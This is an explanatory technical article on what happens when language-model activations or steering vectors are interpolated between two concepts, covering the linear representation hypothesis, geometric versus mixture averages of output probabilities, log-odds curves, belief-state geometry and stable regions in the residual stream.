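# Halfway between two representations: whether interpolated activations and steering vectors behave like mixtures of their endpoints

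## Steering vectors, the linear representation hypothesis and what "between" means

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without retraining it. Many of the directions researchers use run between two concepts, such as from hate to love, or from one character to another. It is not obvious what a model does partway along such a direction. It might produce some of each end, something in between, or nonsense.

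### Activations and steering

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers to compute a probability for every possible next token. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector at each token position. This running vector is called the residual stream, a term that *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) takes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, the vector has 1,600 numbers at each position.

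The residual stream is a running sum, so anyone with access to the model's internals can add another term to it, called a steering vector. Turner and colleagues built theirs from pairs of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the second from the first. They then multiplied the result by a number (the steering strength) and added it while the model processed a new prompt. The unsteered model completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

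A single pair of prompts differs in many incidental ways, so the usual method now averages over many prompts. If a is the mean activation over a set of texts that show behaviour A, and b is the mean over texts that show behaviour B, the difference vector from A to B is b − a. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces how this method developed from the single-pair version, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still adopts it as the simple and well-supported choice.

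A made-up model whose activations have only two numbers can illustrate the arithmetic. The first number measures how theatrical the prose is, and the second runs from the sea (low) to the royal court (high). The model's mean activation is a = (4, 1) when it writes as a pirate, b = (4, 5) when it writes as a court poet, and n = (1, 3) when it writes plain prose. The difference vector from pirate to poet is (0, 4). Adding all of it to the pirate's mean activation gives (4, 5), the poet's mean activation, and adding half gives (4, 3). In a real model, single coordinates rarely have such clear meanings, but the arithmetic is the same.

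### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason to expect that adding a vector to an activation will have a sensible effect is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If there is a direction for "female", moving an activation along it should make the output more female without changing its language, tense or topic.

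The idea is older than today's models. In 2013 Mikolov and others noticed that in word embeddings, where each word has one fixed vector, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports the less well-known later result that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, got 75% of analogies right on one test but under 30% on a larger one. Image researchers meanwhile found directions that put a smile on a generated face, and in 2022 Subramani and others found steering vectors for a frozen language model, though each vector required a new search. That same year, *Toy Models of Superposition* described features as directions in activation space, which became the common wording of the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues count two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and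 447 in 2025.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned the slogan into something one can prove. They look at the very end of the model, where it has compressed the whole context into one vector λ and compares λ with a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). A concept, for them, is something one can change in isolation, such as male to female, which turns "king" into "queen". Capitalisation is a separate concept, because it can vary freely while sex stays put. Suppose the male-to-female concept has a vector v in the sense that they define. Their theorem then has two halves, here for the case of monarchs:

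- the probability of "queen", given that the next word is "king" or "queen", rises steadily as one adds more of v to λ;
- the probability of "King", given that the next word is "king" or "King", does not move.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" uses word pairs to estimate directions for 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The pairs lined up for every concept except the relation of a thing to its part. In one example, the prompt is "Long live the" and the most likely next word is "king". When the male-to-female direction is added at a strength of 0.1, "Queen" overtakes "king". At 0.4, "queen" ranks first, "lady" and "woman" appear below it, and "king" is no longer in the top five.

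This result is real but narrower than its reputation. It covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress and Park and colleagues acknowledge. Turner and colleagues expected steering to work best at earlier layers, and found that it did. The result also concerns contrasts with two natural sides. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, had to extend the theory to cover features with no opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, call the hypothesis a family of claims, of which steering relies on the one about displacements.

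The hypothesis does not imply that every point between two activations means something. Under the theorem, the probability of "queen" rises along the way, but the rise can be gradual or abrupt, and even a perfectly linear readout need not give an equal mixture at the midpoint. The theorem also doesn't fix a scale. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, restates the definition and observes that any positive multiple of the concept's vector has the same qualitative effect, so the direction carries no information about strength. "Halfway" therefore has to be defined by the two endpoints that a researcher picked.

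The average of two activations can be off-manifold, meaning away from the region that activations occupy when the model runs without intervention. Similarly, the midpoint of a straight line between two cities is underground, even though both cities are on the Earth's surface and "west" is a meaningful direction there. The later layers will still compute something from an off-manifold point, but training did not include such inputs. Whether the average is off-manifold for a given pair of concepts has to be tested empirically, even if the model represents concepts as directions.

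### Three computations that go by one name

"Interpolating" between A and B can mean three things. Here, h is the model's activation at the moment of intervention, and t is the interpolation weight, which runs from 0 at A to 1 at B.

A researcher can replace the activation h with (1 − t)a + tb, a point on the line from a to b, where a and b are often the activations for two particular prompts. This removes whatever else h contained at that position.

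Alternatively, one can add a weighted average of two steering vectors. This is the natural choice for persona vectors, which are steering vectors for a character or personality trait. They are usually measured against a neutral baseline n, so v_A = a − n and v_B = b − n. Adding their weighted average to h gives h + (1 − t)v_A + t·v_B, possibly with both vectors multiplied by a steering strength.

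The remaining option is to add a fraction of the difference vector, so that h becomes h + t(b − a).

For the pirate and the poet at t = 0.5, the computations give these results, depending on where the model starts:

| Operation | Starting from plain prose (1, 3) | Starting from the pirate (4, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace with the midpoint | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Add the average of the two persona vectors | (4, 3) | (7, 1) |
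| Add half the difference vector | (1, 5) | (4, 3) |

All three can reach (4, 3), the true midpoint, but the two additive ones reach it from different places. Adding half the difference works if the model is already at A, because

a + 0.5(b − a) = 0.5a + 0.5b.

Adding the average of the persona vectors lands on the midpoint if the model starts at the neutral baseline. In general, it lands on the midpoint plus (h − n), the model's existing displacement from neutral. A model already prompted to act as a pirate ends up at (7, 1), which is more theatrical than either character and still nautical.

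The entry (1, 5) is the one that causes trouble in practice. Adding half of the pirate-to-poet direction to an ordinary assistant makes its prose as courtly as the poet's without making it theatrical, and moves it further from the pirate's than it was before. Someone who expected some of both characters would not get that mixture.

The reason is simple algebra. Split each endpoint into what the two have in common and what is its own: a = s + p and b = s + q. Then

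b − a = q − p, while 0.5a + 0.5b = s + 0.5(p + q).

The shared part s cancels in the difference but remains in full in the average. The part p, which belongs to A alone, enters the difference with a minus sign. So the direction from A to B represents how the endpoints differ, not the behaviour of both. Persona vectors give the same difference as raw means, because the baseline also cancels: v_B − v_A = b − a.

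The baseline matters a great deal when averaging A and B, because an average of their raw activations, used as a steering vector, would consist largely of an offset common to all text. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, model an activation as the sum of a behaviour component, noise and this large offset. They averaged GPT-2-XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and looked up which words each average most resembled. The top five words were the same for all three, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the mean activation for general text, the closest words included "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy and "victorious" for sports. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the same subtraction raised accuracy on six simple tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at one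 layer, though it did not help at every layer.

This is why vectors for single concepts are computed by subtracting a baseline. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) takes the activation for "Tell me about" followed by a concept and subtracts the mean over 100 unrelated nouns. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes subtracting the mean of the whole dataset when no matched opposite is available. Because this removes only what all text has in common, the vector keeps what A and B share relative to the baseline, which in the example is the theatre.

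*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the choice of baseline changes a difference vector. "This film is wonderful" can be compared with the opposite judgement, "This film is awful", or with a sentence that makes no judgement, "This film lasts two hours", and the resulting vectors differ. If the neutral sentence lies exactly midway between the positive and negative ones, the two persona-style vectors, which run from the neutral sentence to each judgement, are opposites. Their average is zero, so adding it has no effect.

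Less extreme versions of this shrinkage occur whenever two vectors point in different directions. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the cosine similarity between concept vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) averages 0.032. Two vectors of equal length at that angle have an average about 72% as long as either one, and each contributes at half its strength. A weak effect at t = 0.5 may therefore reflect only weak steering. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) scales each difference vector so that steering strength alone sets the size of the intervention. This makes vectors comparable but discards the distance from A to B. If (0, 4) is scaled down to length one, a strength of 0.5 moves the pirate an eighth of the way to the poet.

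### What can happen at the midpoint

Six outcomes are worth keeping apart.

- Mixture: the output distribution is a weighted average of the two endpoint distributions, so each sample looks like A or like B. Out of a hundred replies, about fifty are the pirate's and fifty the poet's.
- Intermediate behaviour: the output lies between the endpoints on some scale. Halfway from Tuesday to Thursday, the model answers "Wednesday".
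- Switch: the behaviour stays close to A and then changes to B over a short stretch of the path. Every reply is the pirate's at t = 0.45 and the poet's at t = 0.55.
- Dominance: one endpoint's behaviour persists over most of the path. The poet appears only after t = 0.9.
- A third behaviour, found at neither endpoint: between an eloquent poet and an awkward mathematician, the model writes eloquent mathematics.
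- Breakdown: the output stops being usable text. The model repeats one word until it runs out of room.

The eloquent mathematician example comes from Turner and colleagues, who hoped that steering might activate two styles together even where no training text, and perhaps no prompt, combined them. They did not test this. By the algebra above, a test should add the two vectors, since subtracting one from the other would remove one of the two styles.

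Some of these outcomes can occur together. A switch depends on how sharp the change is, and dominance depends on where along the path it happens, so a path that changes abruptly at t = 0.9 can show both.

Suppose a judge rates each reply at t = 0.5 from 0 (pure pirate) to 100 (pure poet), and the mean is 50. Half the replies may score 0 and half 100, all of them may score 50, or they may be gibberish that the judge could not place. Telling these cases apart requires examining each reply individually, with "neither" as an allowed answer and a separate check for fluency. Turner and colleagues checked fluency by measuring how improbable the steered text was under another language model.

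Pooling across prompts can mislead in the same way. If every prompt has a sharp switch, but half of them switch before the midpoint and half after, the pooled replies at t = 0.5 look exactly like a mixture. Sampling many replies to the same prompt exposes this. So does sweeping t in small steps, which is also necessary for seeing a switch or dominance at all. A model can mix by picking one character for each reply or by picking again at every word, and the two produce very different text.

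The endpoints also need testing under the same intervention, not just with a prompt. If adding v_B at full strength does not produce the poet, a pirate at the midpoint is no evidence that the pirate dominates. This is a real concern, since *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that activations for the two sides of a behaviour overlap considerably along the difference-of-means line, even though a linear classifier can separate them fairly well. A further control for averaged persona vectors is to add v_A alone at half strength. If that produces no pirate, the pirate's absence from the midpoint is no evidence of how the two vectors interact.

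To call behaviour intermediate, we also need a scale fixed before looking at the outputs. The calendar provides one for Tuesday and Thursday, but there is no agreed halfway character between a pirate and a court poet, so almost any odd reply could pass for one after the fact.

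## What a linear model predicts for the halfway point

The linear representation hypothesis leaves open what happens between two activations. At the very end of a language model, however, only the word probabilities are left to compute, and a few lines of algebra show that the halfway point does not give an equal mixture of the two endpoints' probabilities.

### A geometric average

As before, λ is the model's final vector for the context, and the probability of each next word y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). The exponent is the word's logit. Suppose context A produces the vector λ_A and the word probabilities p_A, and context B produces λ_B and p_B. A researcher now replaces the vector with a point on the line between them:

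λ_t = (1 − t)λ_A + tλ_B.

Each word's logit at λ_t is the same weighted average of its two endpoint logits. The exponential turns that average into a product of powers, so

p_t(y) = p_A(y)^(1−t) · p_B(y)^t / Z_t,

where Z_t is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. At t = 0.5 this is the square root of p_A(y) · p_B(y), rescaled, which is a geometric average. A mixture would be the ordinary average, (1 − t)p_A(y) + t·p_B(y).

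The gap between the two is widest when the endpoints disagree. In this invented example, context A almost always continues with "Paris", context B almost always continues with "Berlin", and both leave 5% for "the":

| | "Paris" | "Berlin" | "the" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context A | 0.949 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| Context B | 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.050 |
| Mixture, t = 0.25 | 0.712 | 0.238 | 0.050 |
| Geometric average, t = 0.25 | 0.755 | 0.025 | 0.221 |
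| Mixture, t = 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.050 |
| Geometric average, t = 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.276 | 0.448 |

At the midpoint the most likely word is "the", although it is not the most likely word in either context. "Paris" has a probability of only 0.001 in context B, so its midpoint score, the square root of 0.949 × 0.001, is about 0.03. Any word with a probability slightly above 3% in both contexts would be more likely than either city at t = 0.5. Here "the" is the most likely word from about t = 0.43 to t = 0.57.

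Real models do this too. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) interpolated between a context that favours "Paris" and one that favours "Berlin". Near the midpoint, "the" and "called" gained probability and both cities lost it. In CLIP, a model that matches captions to images, a picture of a black-and-white dog was far more probable halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either end. The midpoint can therefore favour a sensible compromise or filler, depending on what else is in the vocabulary.

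Park and colleagues compare the straight line to a logical AND and prove a result that explains why. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Of all the distributions Q that the last layer can produce, the one at λ_t minimises

(1 − t)·KL(Q ‖ p_A) + t·KL(Q ‖ p_B).

This sum becomes very large if Q gives substantial probability to a word that has almost none at even one endpoint, so only words that are reasonably probable at both endpoints remain likely at the halfway point.

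When the options lie on a scale, the AND can look like intermediate behaviour. Take two bell curves over numbers, centred on 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100. Their geometric average is a bell curve centred on 500 with the same standard deviation, whereas their mixture has two humps. The prediction held only partly when Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, steered last-layer activations of Llama-3.2-1B along such a line. The mean reached 500, but the spread was far wider than predicted. This result belongs with the curved families of concepts discussed later.

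### A curved path that does mix

To get a mixture out of the last layer, one has to average a different quantity, φ(λ), which is the mean of all the word vectors γ(y) weighted by their probabilities under λ. Park and colleagues average φ(λ_A) and φ(λ_B), then find the λ whose φ equals this average. As t runs from 0 to 1, that λ generally traces a curve. Each point on the curve minimises the same sum as before, but with the two distributions inside each divergence swapped, so the sum now heavily penalises leaving out a word that is likely at either endpoint. The result behaves like a logical OR, and "Paris" and "Berlin" both remain likely.

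They describe the result as a linear mixture of the two distributions. Strictly, it is the closest distribution to that mixture that the last layer can produce. A vector of a few thousand numbers cannot produce every distribution over a much larger vocabulary, so the last layer may not be able to produce the exact mixture.

The same arithmetic affects ordinary steering, where a researcher adds a direction instead of interpolating. In one test on Gemma-3-4B, the aim was to change the verb following "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and" from its base form to the third person. Adding the direction to λ eventually favoured "maintains" and "operates", but a good deal of probability first went to "to". In CLIP, steering from cats to dogs briefly made a picture of a cat with a dog the top result. When Park and colleagues instead added the direction to φ in the Gemma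 test, a method they call dual steering, probability moved directly from "maintain" to "maintains".

They prove that dual steering reaches a given level of the target concept with the least disturbance to everything else. The proof makes the strong assumption that a linear probe (a simple classifier on the activation) captures the concept cleanly. The method is also awkward to run because it takes many small steps, each of which depends on how the word vectors vary under the current probabilities. If the model gives "father" almost all the probability, the vectors hardly vary, and the algorithm first has to spread the probability over more words.

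The leak does not always occur. With a difference vector computed from λ itself, plain addition often kept the total probability of the relevant word pairs steady, though the ranking of other words could still shift. Most steering uses difference vectors, so this result supports ordinary practice. It also clarifies the earlier theorem about "king" and "queen", which guarantees that the odds of "king" against "King" stay the same, but allows both words to lose probability to a third.

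### Straight lines in log-odds

If only two answers matter, the geometric average reduces to a simpler rule. Let L be the log-odds of B's answer, meaning the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of A's answer. Then

L_t = (1 − t)L_A + tL_B, and the probability of B's answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−L_t)).

The log-odds follow a straight line, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

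| Log-odds at A and B | t | Probability of B's answer | Under a mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 and +5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| −5 and +5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −8 and +2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| −8 and +2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With endpoints at −5 and +5, moving a quarter of the way along the path has hardly any visible effect. With endpoints at −8 and +2, the model still gives A's answer about 95% of the time at the midpoint, and the two answers become equally likely only at t = 0.8. The two cases differ only in that, in the second, the model is more certain of its answer at A than at B.

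The steepness of the change depends on the total distance between the endpoints in log-odds. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 units. That is 44% of the path from −5 to +5, which is too gradual for most people to call a switch, but only 11% of the path from −20 to +20. So a linear model can produce both a switch and dominance with no curvature in its representations. A sudden change at t = 0.8 gives some information about how confident the model is at the endpoints, but by itself it doesn't reveal the shape of the space between them.

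Some theory supports treating log-odds as the natural scale. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, study a simplified model in which a set of yes-or-no concepts determines the next word. If the log-odds the model has learned for one concept do not depend on the other concepts, the differences between word vectors that vary only in that concept are parallel, at least in the part of the space that the theorem covers. They argue that training by gradient descent pushes towards the same structure even when that condition fails.

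The most direct test on a working language model comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used five personas that chat models normally avoid: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each, they had 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", and for half of them the persona's answer was "Yes". They varied two things at once:

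- the number of example questions already answered in the persona's voice, from 0 to 128;
- the steering strength m of a difference vector for the persona, added at a single layer, from −10 to +10.

They then measured the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave the persona's answer, averaged over 100 random sets of examples. Their formula for the log-odds is

L = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples and a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to each persona. (This γ is unrelated to the word vectors.) They read it in Bayesian terms. Examples are evidence about which persona is speaking, with diminishing returns, while steering changes the prior, the odds before any evidence.

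The formula fits very well. When the researchers held out the results for a few neighbouring values of m and predicted them from the rest, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes for the persona to overtake the default behaviour at a given steering strength, with a correlation of 0.97. The overall fit was similarly good in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B (0.97 to 0.98), but weaker (0.87) for traits that the model was already inclined to show.

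An S-shape alone would be weak evidence, because any probability that rises from near 0 to near 1 has to flatten at both ends. The stronger evidence is that the two influences add up in log-odds, so that four constants account for 725 measurements per persona. This means that where a switch occurs depends on the prompt. A vector that has almost no effect on an empty conversation may cause the switch in one that already contains ten suggestive examples.

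Three features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about midpoints. First, Bigelow and colleagues varied steering strength, which matches t only if the unsteered model is at the neutral end and m stays between 0 and 1. The probability rose in a nearly straight line between −1 and +1, and the bends appeared further out. Second, they fitted averages over many contexts, which can hide sharper switches in single prompts. Third, they used a yes-or-no question, so another word like "the" could not come out as the most probable.

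### Lost length

The shrinkage that comes with averaging two vectors follows a simple formula. For two vectors of length one whose cosine similarity is ρ, the squared length of the point at t is

(1 − t)² + t² + 2t(1 − t)ρ = 1 − 2t(1 − t)(1 − ρ).

If two vectors have equal length and cosine similarity ρ, the squared length of their midpoint (t = 0.5) is (1 + ρ)/2 times the squared length of either vector. The midpoint therefore has about 71% of their length when they are at right angles (ρ = 0), and half when ρ = −0.5.

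Raw activations tend to lose little norm at the halfway point because their shared offset keeps their cosine similarity high. Persona vectors lack that offset and can lose much more, as a later section shows for two film directors.

A transformer's normalisation layers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block uses it, and again before the model computes the logits. If a researcher replaces a whole activation with a short midpoint, the next block therefore receives it at the usual size, and only its direction affects the block's output. The midpoint stays short in the residual stream itself, though, so whatever later layers add to it makes up a larger share of the total than usual.

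Normalisation does not restore the length of a shortened steering vector. It acts on the sum of the vector and the model's own activation, and the activation is usually much longer, so a steering vector that has lost 29% of its length remains weaker.

At the last layer, normalisation also changes the geometric average. If λ_A and λ_B are equally long and at right angles, rescaling the midpoint to their length multiplies every logit by 1.41. This exaggerates any existing preference. In the example with the two capitals, the share of "the" rises from 0.448 to about 0.498.

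One way to avoid losing length is spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, which moves along an arc instead of a straight line. With Ω for the angle between the two unit vectors,

slerp_t(a, b) = [sin((1 − t)Ω)·a + sin(tΩ)·b] / sin Ω.

*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that the result always has length one and that its angle from a grows in proportion to t. The formula fails for exact opposites because, like the North and South Poles, they have no single shortest arc between them.

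At the midpoint, SLERP gives the straight average scaled back up to full length. Elsewhere, SLERP and a rescaled straight line follow the same arc but reach different points on it at a given t. For vectors at right angles, t = 0.25 turns the vector 22.5 degrees under SLERP and about 18.4 degrees under the rescaled line. The difference rarely matters much. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) reports nearly identical results from the two methods in image and caption search. For steering, *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes a version that scales the activation to length one, rotates it and then restores its original length.

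SLERP corrects only the length of the interpolated vector, so a point on the arc can still be off-manifold. It also increases the weight on each endpoint, from 0.5 to 0.71 at the midpoint when the endpoints are at right angles. A control that adds one vector alone should use the same weight.

### The layers in between

The algebra so far concerns the last layer, but most interventions happen much earlier. Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 of 32 because steering worked best there. The later layers contain nonlinear steps, and for a nonlinear function f, the output at the average of a and b generally differs from the average of f(a) and f(b). The two endpoints still lead to λ_A and λ_B, but their midpoint at layer 12 may end up far from the line between λ_A and λ_B at layer 32.

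Any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough distance, so a slight nudge has a roughly proportional effect on the logits. The whole distance from one persona to another need not be small enough. The S-curve that Bigelow and colleagues found after steering at layer 12 is therefore an empirical finding, not a consequence of the softmax algebra. For yes-or-no answers and over a limited range, the remaining layers kept the log-odds roughly linear in steering strength. At large steering strengths the log-odds stopped being linear, and the probability of the persona's answer drifted back to 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

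### When the midpoint would be a true mixture

In a network with nonlinear layers, averaging activations at an earlier layer could also produce a true mixture at the output if that layer linearly represents probabilities rather than their logarithms.

Suppose that text comes from a source with hidden states, such as which of several people is speaking. A reader who cannot observe the state can still hold a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. Write these probabilities as a list η, and let row i of a table M contain the next-word probabilities when the source is in state i. The best prediction is then

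p = ηM,

which is linear in η. If the activation is linear in η as well, the midpoint between the activations for η_A and η_B is the activation for an even blend of the two beliefs. Provided the later layers turn that belief into the right prediction, the output is 0.5p_A + 0.5p_B. In the case of the pirate and the court poet, the model at the midpoint would be in the state it reaches when the text leaves it undecided between them.

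There is good evidence that small transformers store beliefs this way. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, simple machines that jump between hidden states and emit a token at each jump. One of these machines, Mess3, has three hidden states, so every belief about its current state is a point in a triangle. The beliefs an ideal observer passes through form a fractal. When the researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream to these beliefs, the map's outputs formed the same fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which text, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

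For a process called RRXOR, whose third bit depends on two earlier random bits, no single layer contained the full set of beliefs, but all the layers together did. An intervention at one layer would therefore move only part of the belief. Shai and colleagues read beliefs out of the model without changing them, so they did not test how altering a belief affects the output.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did run that test on ordinary language models, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters (e.g. "F Q V F Q ...") generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to appear in the training data. At the best layer, linear probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief states. The researchers then shifted the activations at the last few positions from the current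 belief to a different one. In the final third of the layers, this moved the model's predictions close to those the new belief implies, whereas injecting a random belief did not.

This comes close to demonstrating mixing, because whenever the injected belief was uncertain between hidden states, the correct prediction was by definition a weighted average of their distributions. But Balcells and colleagues chose beliefs that real sequences would produce rather than midpoints between two arbitrary ones. They also acknowledge that the effect might come entirely from the part of the belief that determines the next token. And when they intervened in early layers, later layers appeared to restore the original prediction.

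Their probes also found the logarithms of the next-token probabilities in the residual stream. When whole activations are averaged, the averaged belief implies a mixture but the averaged log-probabilities imply a geometric average, so the two no longer agree. The experiments suggest that the model computes the log-probabilities from the belief. If so, averaging before that step should give something closer to a mixture, and averaging after it should give something closer to a geometric average. No one has yet compared the two directly.

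The evidence from natural text is much thinner. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as beliefs over a few hidden states would. In five of the 13 candidates, the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did in at least one of two tests. The most promising candidate seemed to track grammatical person, and steering towards its corners worked better than for any other group. But its predictive advantage held only near the corners and disappeared in the interior, where a halfway point would lie.

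The prediction also depends on what the points in the geometry represent. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) distinguishes belief geometry, where each point is a set of probabilities over a variable's values, from concept geometry, the arrangement of the values themselves. The point halfway between Tuesday and Thursday represents an even chance of either day in belief geometry, but may well represent Wednesday in concept geometry. One residual stream can contain both kinds, and a difference vector between two mean activations does not separate them.

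Even when the midpoint is a belief divided evenly between pirate and poet, the text that follows depends on how long the intervention lasts. If a researcher sets the activation to the midpoint only once, the first nautical word is evidence for the pirate, so the belief shifts and the rest of the reply should stay in character. If the researcher resets the activation to the midpoint at every token, the belief stays evenly divided, and each word is a new choice between pirate and poet.

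## Halfway between two prompts: flat regions and sudden switches

The last-layer algebra does not cover an activation that most of the network has yet to process. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied that case in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* by interpolating between the activations of two prompts right after the first layer. For many pairs, the output hardly changes near either end of the path and changes abruptly in between.

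### The experiment

Let a and b be the last-token activations of prompts A and B after the first layer. Janiak and colleagues ran the model on prompt A but replaced a with a + t(b − a), for 50 evenly spaced values of t from 0 to 1, and let the remaining layers run as usual. For each t, they measured the distance d(t) between the final activation, just before the model converts it into word probabilities, and its value in an ordinary run on A. They then plotted d(t)/d(1) against t. If the later layers were linear, the plot would be a straight diagonal.

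One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" instead of "very". The language model Qwen2-0.5B most often continues the first with "quiet" and the second with "a". The curves for this pair and two others that the researchers considered dissimilar were flat, then jumped, then were flat again. The researchers call the flat stretches stable regions. The curves were nearly straight for three similar pairs, including "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". The researchers conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions, while similar prompts probably share one.

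The claim about similar prompts is the weaker of the two. The path from "mist" to "dust" may be too short for a bend to show, and dividing by d(1) hides its length. The way prompts were sorted is also debatable, since "call her" and "call him" counted as dissimilar while "pages of" and "pages in" counted as similar. The two groups behaved more alike in larger Qwen2 models. The researchers suggest this may be because more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, whether two prompts share a region depends on the model as well as on their meaning.

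The evidence for the jump itself is broader. Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books and ran them through five models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The curves were steeper in larger models and later in training. In untrained models they were almost straight, so the architecture alone does not produce the jump. The steepest slope within each pair also increased, so the steepening is not merely due to jumps lining up better across pairs, which can make a median curve look steeper.

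Along these paths in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates (units that let a signal through or hold it back) changed sign, but the output typically jumped only once, so a boundary between regions is not a single gate turning on or off. When the researchers interpolated after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B's 28 layers, the jump was smoother but still large and near the middle of the path. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, Google's family of open models, and they did not explain the exception.

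### What lies at the far end

In the pairs that differ only in their last token, the far end of the path is exactly an ordinary run on B. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at all earlier positions are the same for both prompts.

The 1,000 unrelated pairs differ because at t = 1 only the last position holds B's activation. The other nine still hold A's text, and every later layer can read from them. The endpoint is therefore a hybrid of the two prompts, and d(1) is the distance from A to this hybrid. So the results on model size and training show that the output changes suddenly, but not that it changes to what the model would write after B.

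Even in the clean pairs, interpolating after one layer mostly mixes the two final tokens rather than the whole prompts, because only one layer has been able to bring information from earlier words into the last position. An activation after layer 7 can hold more of the prompt, so the smoother jump there is more comparable to steering.

The distance from A also doesn't show what the model predicts inside the jump. An output at half the full distance could lie between A's output and B's, or somewhere else entirely. For the dissimilar pairs, Janiak and colleagues plotted the logit of B's top word minus that of A's top word, and this difference jumped in much the same way. But it covers only those two words, so the plot would not show if a third word became the most likely one in the middle, as "the" did between "Paris" and "Berlin".

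### Why the softmax does not explain the jump

The linear model's S-curve cannot account for the flat ends and steep middle of these plots, because the S-shape arises when the softmax converts logits into probabilities, and Janiak and colleagues measured distance before that step. If they had interpolated at the final layer, d(t) would have been exactly t times d(1), so the bend must come from the layers between the interpolation and the final layer.

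The logit difference supports the same conclusion. In the linear model the log-odds follow a straight line, but here the log-odds themselves jumped.

Bigelow and colleagues found that log-odds are roughly linear in steering strength, which seems to conflict with this. But their averages could hide jumps in individual prompts, and they steered later in the model, which left fewer layers to sharpen the change. They also moved along a single persona direction rather than all the way from one prompt's activation to another's.

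### Where the plateaus come from

Janiak and colleagues were following up *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024), which began with a theoretical prediction. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap, and each active feature slightly interferes with the others. To compute reliably, the model would have to suppress small disturbances. On this account, a small step from A towards B leaves the output unchanged because the later layers suppress the first traces of B as noise.

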